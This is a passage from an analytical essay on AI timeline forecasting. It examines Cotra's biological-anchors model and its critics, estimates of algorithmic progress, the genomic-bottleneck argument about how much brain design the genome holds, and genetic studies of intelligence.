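F is the computing the network does per subjective second, the time the network takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a network of that size needs. H is the horizon length, which is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse.

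Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times the central estimate for the brain, because the designs of 2020 seemed cruder than nature's. P was about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, as in one of Cotra's examples, the network needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ training examples. Training takes about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP if each training example lasts one subjective second, and about 2 × 10³⁸ if each lasts a year.

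Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A network that predicts the next word finds out immediately whether it was right, so its horizon is about a second. Learning to master unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do might have a horizon of an hour. Cotra calculated that training a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size to do this would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

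The argument for long horizons started from how much experience machines needed to learn. AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play to reach a level that people reach in a few years. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Cotra doubted that researchers could design a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's. They might instead have to train a network to become a good learner, as evolution did with animals. Evolution's feedback took a generation, often several months or years, so training might need equally long horizons.

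Cotra also gave reasons why short horizons might be enough. People could reward each step that seemed likely to lead to a good result, as adults praise children for doing homework. A network could also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long chains. The reasoning models that appeared in 2024 do something similar, and their success makes the longest horizons look less necessary.

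The genome anchor combines the brain's computing power with a network that has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Such a small network needs far fewer examples, but Cotra assumed that each example would last for years. The medians in the table come from Epoch AI's guide. In Cotra's own text, the neural network medians are between about 10³¹ and 10³⁸.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
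|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| All the computing done by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these suggests | – | 10% |

Cotra's model gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

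### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought more careful work of this kind could not help. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but not the second. He thought the brain gives almost no information about the third, because it evolved through a process unlike engineering.

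Yudkowsky compared the argument to predicting that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, about the power the brain uses. Nobody would predict that, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. He thought the same was true of computation. The analogy goes too far, because training a network with more compute usually makes it more capable, while supplying a program with more electricity does not. Still, he was right that the brain's computing power does not determine how much engineers will need to build AGI.

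Yudkowsky's most specific criticism concerned algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two or three years. If the same rate had held in the past, algorithms would have become only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, and researchers could have reproduced any AI system of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and 50 times the compute. Yudkowsky did not believe this, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to train networks with more than a few layers.

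A chess experiment that Christiano described in the comments helps explain the disagreement. With a modern program, a competitor could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware contributed more to reaching the 1995 standard. But the old programs basically could not reach modern standards however much computing they had. Software therefore looks much more important for reaching the 2015 standard, and no single rate of algorithmic progress describes both cases.

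Cotra's defenders thought Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the report. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objects that most of his criticism targets assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for bounding the date. Training one enormous network is a brute-force approach. If it would work, its cost gives a rough upper limit on the date, and anyone who finds a cheaper method will finish earlier.

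Carl Shulman, another commenter, defended the emphasis on computing power. He thought it was the largest source of change because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour in AI had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a constant number of researchers still produces better algorithms every year, so slow growth in labour doesn't make the researchers' contribution small.

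The defence based on limits is sound, but it weakens the case for 2050 as a median. If most of the anchors are upper limits, and new knowledge can only reduce the computing power needed, the true date is more likely to fall before 2050 than after it. Yudkowsky made the same point, but his own forecast was less impressive. In 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for AI that would go on to transcend human abilities.

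### The reassessments of 2026

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander looked back at Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040 in 2022, and by 2026 the forecasters Alexander followed mostly expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander thought most of the report's premises had held up well, and he attributed the forecast's error mainly to one number.

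He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's data with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had built an updated model. Both forecasters had been close on spending and chip prices, but they had expected algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, and it had been about 200%, or threefold. As a result, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

Compounding turns this into a large difference in dates. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, after T years it has grown by gᵀ. To grow by n orders of magnitude it must reach 10ⁿ, so gᵀ = 10ⁿ and

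T = n ÷ log₁₀(g)

GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range was roughly twelve orders of magnitude higher:

- At 3.6-fold growth: 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years
- At 10.7-fold growth: 12 ÷ 1.029 ≈ 12 years

Correcting algorithmic progress alone would raise growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold and shorten the wait to 13 years, so this correction explains most of the difference. A 1,000-fold error in the anchor moves the date by only about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. The date therefore depends more on the growth rate than on the disputes about synapses and dendrites.

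Adding 22 years to 2020 gives 2042. Cotra arrived at 2050 by assuming that growth would slow after 2025. From then on, spending would double every two years and the price of computing would halve every two and a half. Combined with Cotra's assumption about algorithms, these rates give about 2.5-fold growth a year, so growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 30 years. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox ran it with Epoch AI's numbers.

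Cotra had warned about this part of the report, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could work directly on image tests but had no transformative model to practise on. This moved the estimate further from the rate Epoch AI later measured. Alexander explains the gap by saying that AlexNet's level had become an easy target with few savings left to find, while the frontier had much more room for improvement.

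Alexander also used METR's time horizons to judge the anchors. He ruled out the shortest horizon because AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds. But METR measures the length of a task that a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the time before training gives useful feedback. A model could learn from short examples and then complete long tasks, so METR's results don't show which anchor was right.

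A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that Alexander had been too kind to the method. Alexander thought the unlikely anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. The critic compared this to an economist's growth forecast that included both the Second Coming and a gift of technology from aliens. A prime minister would have good reason to distrust the rest of that forecast, even though the two might cancel out. The critic also argued that reasoning models were the kind of new method Yudkowsky had expected, because they improved AI without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Alexander had considered them too small a change to count.

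The reply is right that cancelling errors do not validate a method. The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. They learn with the same basic networks as earlier models, so they are hardly a new approach to building minds, but part of their improvement comes from computing done after training, which Cotra's formula leaves out.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, found a different weakness, which Alexander reported in the blog's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had assumed that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. This figure drew on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, as well as on the energy efficiency of the V100 chip. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

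This matters because the forecast starts with the requirement as of 2020 and lowers it each year. If the same comparisons had set the requirement for 2000, the algorithmic progress Cotra assumed, one halving every two and a half years, would have reduced it 256-fold by 2020. That is 2.4 orders of magnitude, almost all of the assumed gap. The objection supports Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knew how much computing AGI needed at a given level of knowledge.

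### How quickly algorithms improve

The figure of threefold progress a year is disputed. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a little under threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also arrived at about threefold, but for the cost of running models. The price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. The researchers looked only at models that anyone can download, to limit the effect of companies' pricing decisions, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about three for algorithms.

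*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, gives a much higher estimate. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks the least training compute any model had needed to reach each of several levels of ability. The median rate of improvement across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. The paper forecasts an improvement of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

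These numbers apply to catching up with abilities that some model already has. A later developer can use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, to get similar results with much less compute. Distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed to go beyond the best existing model by as much. This is a problem if the 60-fold rate is applied to Cotra's forecast. If compute also grew 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow more than 200-fold a year and cross twelve orders of magnitude in about five years, so transformative AI would have arrived in 2025.

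*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that even the threefold figure is misleading for training. It estimates that, apart from the switch to the transformer, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. Most of the rest would come from better data, software tuned to particular chips, and new kinds of training that are hard to express as a reduction in compute.

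The essay identifies two ways to overstate the rate. One arises because the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with size. If that advantage were ten times as large for the models of 2025 as for those of 2018, a researcher comparing the two years could find a tenfold algorithmic gain even if nobody had improved the transformer in between. The other is double counting. If a company buys more chips, finds that they run less efficiently together, and restores the old efficiency with better software, it may record an algorithmic gain that is already included in its hardware growth.

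Training a model to match GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in 2026, a 600-fold fall. The essay suggests a plausible breakdown: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from optimised software and 8-fold from better data. If those guesses are right, the improvements other than hardware together cut the cost 100-fold, or a little less than twofold a year.

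If this account is correct, Cotra's 30% was close to the rate for core learning methods. It was still too low for the forecast, which needed to include every way of reducing the compute required, including improvements in data and training methods. Threefold a year is a reasonable estimate for forecasting the frontier, although the true rate could be nearer twofold. The higher rates are more relevant to how soon other developers can copy a system once somebody has built it.

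### A forecast of less than 1%

The same comparison with the brain can support a much later date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten events that would all have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Together, the events had to lead by 2043 to AI that does nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour, on a large scale and with robot bodies where necessary.

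| Steps | Probability | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Great progress, less certain for open-ended work |
| AGI learns faster than people | 40% | Still unmet, since models keep little from experience after training |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Prices are falling quickly for abilities AI already has |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | Success so far in narrow jobs |
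| Industry massively expands chip and power production | 46% | Rapid growth, final requirement unknown |
| Regulation, delay caused by AI, war, pandemics and depression do not derail it | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 95% | Undecided until 2043 |

Multiplied together, the ten probabilities come to 0.4%.

The lowest probability depends heavily on a high estimate of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need computing power within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. They also thought hardware was five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve by no more than about two orders in 15 years.

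At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, one human-equivalent AI would need about 50,000 H100 chips, and a budget of $25 an hour would leave a twentieth of a cent per chip per hour. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten V100s would be enough. They cost about $100,000 in total, or less than $3 an hour over four years of continuous use, before electricity. In hardware terms, the cost step can therefore look almost impossible or already complete, depending on which of these two published estimates of the brain's computing power is used.

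The fall in prices since 2023 makes 16% look too low. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, a rate that would cut it 100-fold in two to three years. But the cost of running the tests used to measure performance stayed flat or rose, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. Nobody yet knows what a system that could do nearly all human work would cost.

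If success on cost were certain, the total would rise only from 0.4% to 2.5%, and if chips and power were certain too, it would reach about 5%. The rest of the pessimism comes from multiplying the other eight probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any calculation with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they believed they had allowed properly for the links between steps. The estimate is most open to doubt on those links. An AI good enough to complete the first two steps could help design chips, write more efficient software and control robots, which would make several later steps much likelier than they look now. If every step had a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the total would be 35%.

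## How much of the brain's design the genome contains

The brain's computing power gives little idea of how hard it will be to find the right program. The genetic argument is that the program can't be very large. The inherited instructions for growing a brain are mostly in the DNA of a fertilised cell, so the size of the genome should limit how much design there is to discover.

### The genome and the wiring

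Each base pair, the unit of DNA, has four possible values and so can store 2 bits. The genome's capacity can be compared with a list that names the neuron at the receiving end of every synapse:

- 3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes
- log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36 bits to pick out one neuron among 86 billion
- 10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 450 terabytes
- 3.6 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 6 × 10⁹ = 600,000

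The list is 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if the genome had nothing else to describe. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and reached almost the same figure in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Less compact ways of recording the wiring make the gap wider. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (De Domenico, 2025) calculates that a table with one bit for every possible pair of neurons would need 10²² bits.

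A small animal's genome can be large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point out that the genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* has room for about 2 × 10⁸ bits, while a full table of possible connections among its 302 neurons needs only about 90,000 bits. The human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

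A large brain must therefore grow by rules. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is the same length whether it wires a grid of a hundred neurons or a billion. Real neurons follow more complicated rules, some of which depend on marker molecules on cell surfaces, and many brain regions repeat similar groups of neurons. The length of the connection list is therefore a poor measure of how much design the brain contains.

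### Kurzweil's estimate

Ray Kurzweil concluded that the brain's design must be fairly simple. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he wrote that removing repeated sequences reduces the genome to 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. He explained the much larger amount of wiring in the brain by saying that connections start out partly random and then organise themselves in response to experience.

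By 2010 his figure was 50 million bytes. He assigned half of this, 25 million bytes, to the brain and equated it with about a million lines of computer code.

Kurzweil described the 50 million bytes as the result of lossless compression, which shortens a file so that a computer can recover the original exactly. That is hard to believe. *Kolmogorov Complexity, String Information, Panspermia and the Fermi Paradox* reports that 46% of the human genome consists of recognisable repeats. Deleting all of them would leave about 400 megabytes, eight times Kurzweil's figure, and a lossless file would also have to record how the copies of each repeat differ. His number makes more sense as a guess about how much of the DNA matters. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) estimates that amount at about 200 megabytes, by counting the 2% of the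 genome that codes for proteins and assuming that a quarter of the rest regulates genes.

Genome length is a crude guide to an animal's complexity. The marbled lungfish, for example, has a genome more than 40 times as large as the human one. But the genetic argument depends only on an upper limit, and 750 megabytes is an upper limit regardless of which DNA is useful.

### The dispute of 2010

In August 2010 Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to a press report, he expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain by 2020, that is, to understand it well enough to reproduce its functions in software. His premise, according to the report, was that the brain's design is in the genome.

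In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, called that premise "utterly false". He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools with switches that make cells respond to their surroundings, and said the brain results from billions of cells interacting as they grow. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that takes only 138 bytes of DNA to specify. RHEB helps control how cells multiply, but biologists could not learn this from its sequence alone and had to experiment on RHEB and the proteins it acts on.

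Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, and that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He expected researchers to learn the brain's design by studying brains. He cited the genome in one of several arguments against the claim that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. In his view, the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment.

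Myers rejected this narrower claim too. If a small amount of information starts a process and later interactions add more, the starting amount does not limit the complexity of the result. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), he compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

The neurologist Steven Novella thought Myers had been too harsh but mostly agreed with him. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he noted that both Kurzweil and Myers accepted that nobody could reverse-engineer the brain from its genome alone. His main objection was that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. Novella also doubted Kurzweil's claim that the cortex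 repeats one basic module about a billion times, because each copy has its own meaningful connections to other regions and to the body.

### The shortest program

Part of this disagreement comes from using "information" in different senses. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov defined one of them precisely. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. A string of a billion alternating zeros and ones has a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The results of a billion coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a billion bits, because no program that produces them can be much shorter than the list itself.

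*A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) applies this idea to the brain. Listing all the brain's connections may take a petabyte (a million gigabytes), but the shortest program that generates them could be many orders of magnitude smaller. The paper suggests that this program consists of rules by which connections organise themselves, as they do when fibres from the eye form an orderly map in the brain.

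A related quantity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program for x when the program can use y for free. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, compares a computer that turns a program into an output with the development that turns DNA into an organism. With that comparison, the most that the genome's size can establish is:

K(newborn brain | cell, womb, chemistry, chance events) ≤ 6 × 10⁹ bits, plus a small constant

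On this definition, Kurzweil was right that the interactions between proteins do not add to the length of the program, if they follow from the genome and the laws of chemistry. Biologists had to work hard to discover what RHEB does, but its effects follow from its sequence, the sequences of its partners and the state of the cells around it. Myers was right that information can also come from outside the genome. A computer can run games because somebody installed them, and the number of transistors in its processor does not limit their size. The genome's size is therefore a useful limit only if little of the design comes from elsewhere.

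Chance events add a great deal of detail to the brain but probably little design. De Domenico notes that genes switch on and off partly at random and that growth is noisy, so one genome can produce many different wirings. A description of a particular newborn's brain would have to include all these accidents and might be almost as long as the full list of its connections. But another set of accidents would also have produced a working brain, so an engineer could use a random number generator instead. Myers objected that every neuron of the cortex's main type is unique in ways the genome doesn't specify. This would prevent anyone from copying a particular person from a short program, but they could still build a working brain as long as the differences are accidental.

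### What the cell and the womb add

Kolmogorov proved that changing the programming language changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That amount need not be small. If DNA is written in a language that only cells can read, the translating program would have to include a description of the cell.

*A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set* (2009) argues that this description should be much shorter than the description of the untrained brain, because the same cellular machinery builds organisms of vastly different complexity. That shows the machinery is general, but it can still be complicated, just as an operating system runs thousands of different programs and is larger than most of them.

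A better reason is that the genome already describes most of the machinery. DNA contains the genes for the proteins that copy and read it. The rest is the arrangement of molecules in the fertilised egg, the laws of chemistry and whatever the womb contributes. The womb supplies food, oxygen and hormones, which seem poorly suited to specifying detailed circuits. Some evidence also suggests that complicated behaviour doesn't depend on a mother's care. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. But these pups developed in their biological mothers' wombs, so the experiment doesn't test the womb's contribution. That contribution is probably small, though nobody has measured it.

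Even if the cell and womb added nothing to the brain's design, an engineer could not simply run the genome as a program, because a computer has no cells to carry out the genome's instructions. The basic equations of chemistry fit in a textbook, but no computer could apply them to every molecule of a growing embryo. The engineer would have to write rules for wiring and learning directly. That program might be shorter than the genome, which also contains instructions for the rest of the body, or longer, because the programmer would have to describe many useful things that cells already do.

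### What experience adds

If the adult brain had 10¹⁴ synapses and each stored 4.7 bits independently of the others, the total would be about 59 terabytes, nearly 80,000 times the genome's capacity. *A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory* likewise estimates that the untrained brain contains megabytes of information and the trained brain terabytes, and it recommends looking for the untrained brain first.

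Novella objects that these two cannot be separated, because the brain needs experience even to form its basic circuits. This is true of some circuits but not all. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments on ferrets in which cells in the visual system came to respond most strongly to lines at particular angles before the animals had opened their eyes. This happened even when researchers silenced the cells' spontaneous activity.

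The experience that a developing brain needs also seems to be quite ordinary, since children in very different homes and countries all learn to see and speak. An AI developer can supply pictures, sounds and text without having to invent them, so this information does not add to the design that somebody must discover. But a small design is useless without a great deal of data. In existing language models, a fairly short program sets out the network and its learning rule, and enormous quantities of text determine most of what the weights contain.

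### Why a short design can be hard to find

If Kurzweil's estimate of 50 million bytes (4 × 10⁸ bits) is correct, there are 2^(4 × 10⁸) possible designs of that length, a number with about 120 million digits, which is too many to test one by one. Even a complete map of the brain's wiring would not provide a sure way to find the shortest program for it, because mathematicians have proved that no procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program, called Kolmogorov complexity, in every case.

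But counting the candidates makes the search look harder than it may be, because a large share of them might work.

In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) provide a rare measurement of that share. Their artificial genomes each consist of 54 numbers that control how simulated chemicals spread across a grid, where cells divide and how they connect. Even at 8 bits per number, about 10¹³⁰ genomes are possible. They grew networks from 50,000 random genomes and had each network try to balance a pole on a moving cart. About 95% did badly, but 769, or one in 65, got a perfect or nearly perfect score. On a harder task, in which the network swings a jointed arm upwards, 87 of 5,000 succeeded.

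A huge number of possible designs can therefore be easy to search if good ones are common. But balancing a pole is a very simple task, and the researchers had built the growth rules so that genomes would tend to produce plausible networks. Nobody knows what share of 50-megabyte programs would have human-level intelligence. Evolution found at least one such design, but it took an enormous amount of time and an enormous number of animals. In her evolution anchor, Cotra tried to estimate how much computing nervous systems did over that time.

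A short description can also omit almost all the computation needed to produce what it describes. Zador gives the example of specifying a superb Go player in one sentence, as the network that plays as well as possible given the rules of the game. A short program could search for this network by testing every network up to some size, but it would not finish before the stars burned out. So even if a short program for human-level intelligence exists, people might not be able to write it, or the program they could write might run too slowly to be useful.

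### Innate ability

Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that the many AI researchers who credited animals' quick learning to a very good learning algorithm had been looking for the wrong thing. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and a colt can walk within hours. A species born with 98% of its adult ability will usually outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn, provided both end up equally capable.

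The bottleneck might even be an advantage. A genome too small to store every connection has to store general wiring rules, and these may work in situations the animal's ancestors never met.

If this is right, premise 4 is harder to satisfy than it looks. Bostrom hoped that the brain used perhaps two or three learning rules and little inborn circuitry. On Zador's account, researchers would also have to replace what hundreds of millions of years of natural selection put into the wiring. He concluded that a machine that can do what people do would have to follow the brain's design principles. That conclusion looks weaker now. In 2019 he wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning, but they have since overtaken most adults on many tests of these abilities, without a wiring plan copied from the cortex. His point about animal skills has held up better,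 since robots still struggle with household work.

### Experiments with artificial genomes

Shuvaev and colleagues, a group that includes Zador, tested whether a small "genome" can produce a network that performs well from the start. In their setup, a large neural network does the task and a smaller one serves as the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, and the small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair generates all of the large network's weights.

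They trained the large network briefly on the task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and then used the small network's output as the large network's new starting weights. For handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times, then measured how well a newly generated network performed before any further training.

| Task | Compression | Score before practice | Score after ordinary training |
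|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting small colour photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | About 3,500-fold | Close to the trained level | – |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level | – |

Guessing would score 10% on the first three. Shuffling the generated weights for the digit task lowered the score to 10%, so the arrangement of the weights mattered.

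The compressed networks started ahead but did not learn faster. On the photographs, their scores rose along the same curve as those of random networks, starting from a later point. Their innate ability was sometimes too specific, and a genome for recognising digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. But a genome for the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did. Ordinary training often taught the cheetah to slide along on its back or head, while cheetahs controlled by compressed networks ran normally and adapted sooner when the researchers raised gravity by half.

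These compression ratios depend on how wasteful the original network was. The digit network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and its genome had 1,973, which is 322 times fewer. But Barabási and colleagues report that a simple network with a single layer of 7,840 weights reaches 93% accuracy on the same digits. The genome is only about four times smaller than that network.

Their own 2023 study used rules closer to biology. Each neuron has an activity level for each of several genes, and the strength of a connection depends on how the two neurons' genes interact. In one version, a gene is most active at one point on a grid of neurons and less active further away, much as chemical signals fade with distance in an embryo. The number of rules then doesn't depend on the number of neurons. With 4,000-fold compression, a network scored above 80% on the handwritten digits without practice.

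As a control, they also built the weights from fixed random patterns, with no biological rules, and adjusted only how much of each pattern to use. This worked about as well on the multi-layer network. Most of the 4,000-fold compression is therefore possible because recognising digits takes few adjustable numbers, and only a little of it can come from a special advantage of growing a network from genes.

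Another of their tests is closer to what premise 4 requires because it measured the ability to learn. The networks saw one example each of five unfamiliar written characters and then had to recognise new examples. An uncompressed network scored 89.5%, one compressed 25-fold scored 89.3%, and one compressed 1,000-fold scored 83.2%. A small set of wiring rules can thus prepare a network to learn something new, at least when the new tasks closely resemble the old ones. Compressing the learning rules themselves has gone less well. Medvid and colleagues cite an earlier attempt by Palm and others in which a simple version of the bottleneck led to poor performance.

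*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) used the idea to connect repeated modules. The networks receive a stream of binary digits and must determine, for example, whether the last n digits contain an odd or even number of ones. A module of 20 to 80 neurons first learns the task for two digits. The researchers then add a copy for three digits, another for four, and so on. The connections inside each copy stay fixed, and a small genome network generates the connections from one module to the next.

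With 80 neurons per module and sequences of up to 40 digits, direct training has to set about 240,000 of these connections. The genome network needs far fewer adjustable numbers, and that number hardly grows with sequence length. Networks with small modules also withstood random damage to their connections better when a genome had generated those connections. This partly supports Kurzweil's idea that a brain can reuse modules without much extra genetic information. It also bears on Novella's reply that each copy needs its own connections, because here a short rule generated connections that differed slightly between modules. But the copies did nearly the same job, and distant regions of the cortex are unlikely to be that similar. Some genome networks also took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

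### Compressing a solution and discovering one

The review *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes the genome network of Shuvaev and colleagues as reproducing weights that ordinary training had already found. This is slightly unfair, since the repeated cycles also pushed the large network towards solutions that were easy to compress. Still, every cycle relied on a full-sized network, which for the digits was trained by gradient descent on 10,000 labelled pictures. The experiment shows that a solution existing methods could already find has a short description.

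The other two studies are better evidence about discovery. Barabási and colleagues and Hamidi and colleagues adjusted the wiring rules directly, without imitating a finished set of weights. But both groups also knew the right answer to every training example and chose types of network already known to be capable of the task. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that evolution is a slow and inefficient algorithm with no gradient to follow.

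For human-level AI, the finished solution to copy would be a human brain, but nobody has a full record of a human brain's connections and their strengths. The alternative is to search for a design directly, which requires a way to score designs that are only partly right. Digits, video games and odd-or-even puzzles come with such a score. It would be much harder to write a test for general intelligence that rewarded every useful step but not tricks like the cheetah sliding on its back, and the small size of the genome doesn't make writing one any easier.

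## What genetic studies of intelligence have found

The size of the genome limits how long the brain's inherited design can be, but it does not show which parts of the DNA matter or what they do. Geneticists have looked for those parts by comparing people who score differently on cognitive tests and by comparing humans with other apes. They have found many, so their results are a good test of the claim that the design behind human intelligence only needs to be discovered.

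### How an association study works

At most positions in the genome, nearly everyone has the same unit of DNA. A variant is a difference that some people have and others lack. Because chromosomes come in pairs, a person usually carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. A genome-wide association study tests millions of variants, one at a time, for a link with some trait. For each one, researchers fit an equation such as:

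test score = a + b × number of copies + adjustments for age, sex and ancestry

Here b is the average difference in score associated with each extra copy of a variant. The tests overlap, but they are equivalent to about a million independent tests. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50,000 irrelevant variants would pass by chance. Researchers therefore use a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million.

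A variant that passes the statistical test may still not cause the difference. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so the variant can be a marker for another one nearby.

Geneticists turned to this method after a decade of testing "candidate genes", which they had picked in advance as likely to matter. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* notes that those results failed to replicate. The new method's results do replicate, but the effects are tiny.

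### Thousands of variants with small effects

The largest association study of intelligence is *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026). It combined data on 490,700 people and found 620 separate variants associated with intelligence. Most of the data came from UK Biobank, a medical research database whose participants could take a reasoning test of 13 or 14 questions. The test is a rough measure, since the scores of people who took it twice correlated at only about 0.6.

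About 38% of the participants never took the test, so the researchers estimated their scores from 82 other pieces of information. To check the method, they hid some real scores and estimated them, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the real scores. They think the estimated scores probably also reflect influences such as social and economic position.

Genetic studies of schooling are much larger than studies of intelligence, because medical researchers routinely ask people how long they spent in education. Okbay, Wu and colleagues analysed data on 3,037,499 people and found 3,952 genetic variants associated with time in education (*Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, 2022). One copy of the median variant is associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling.

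Traits like these are polygenic, meaning that very many variants each have a small effect on them. Researchers can combine these effects into a polygenic score by multiplying each variant's effect (b) by the number of copies a person carries and adding up the results. Okbay and colleagues' score accounts for 12% to 16% of the variance (a measure of how much people differ) in schooling. The previous study, with about 1.1 million people, had reached 11% to 13%, so nearly tripling the sample added little.

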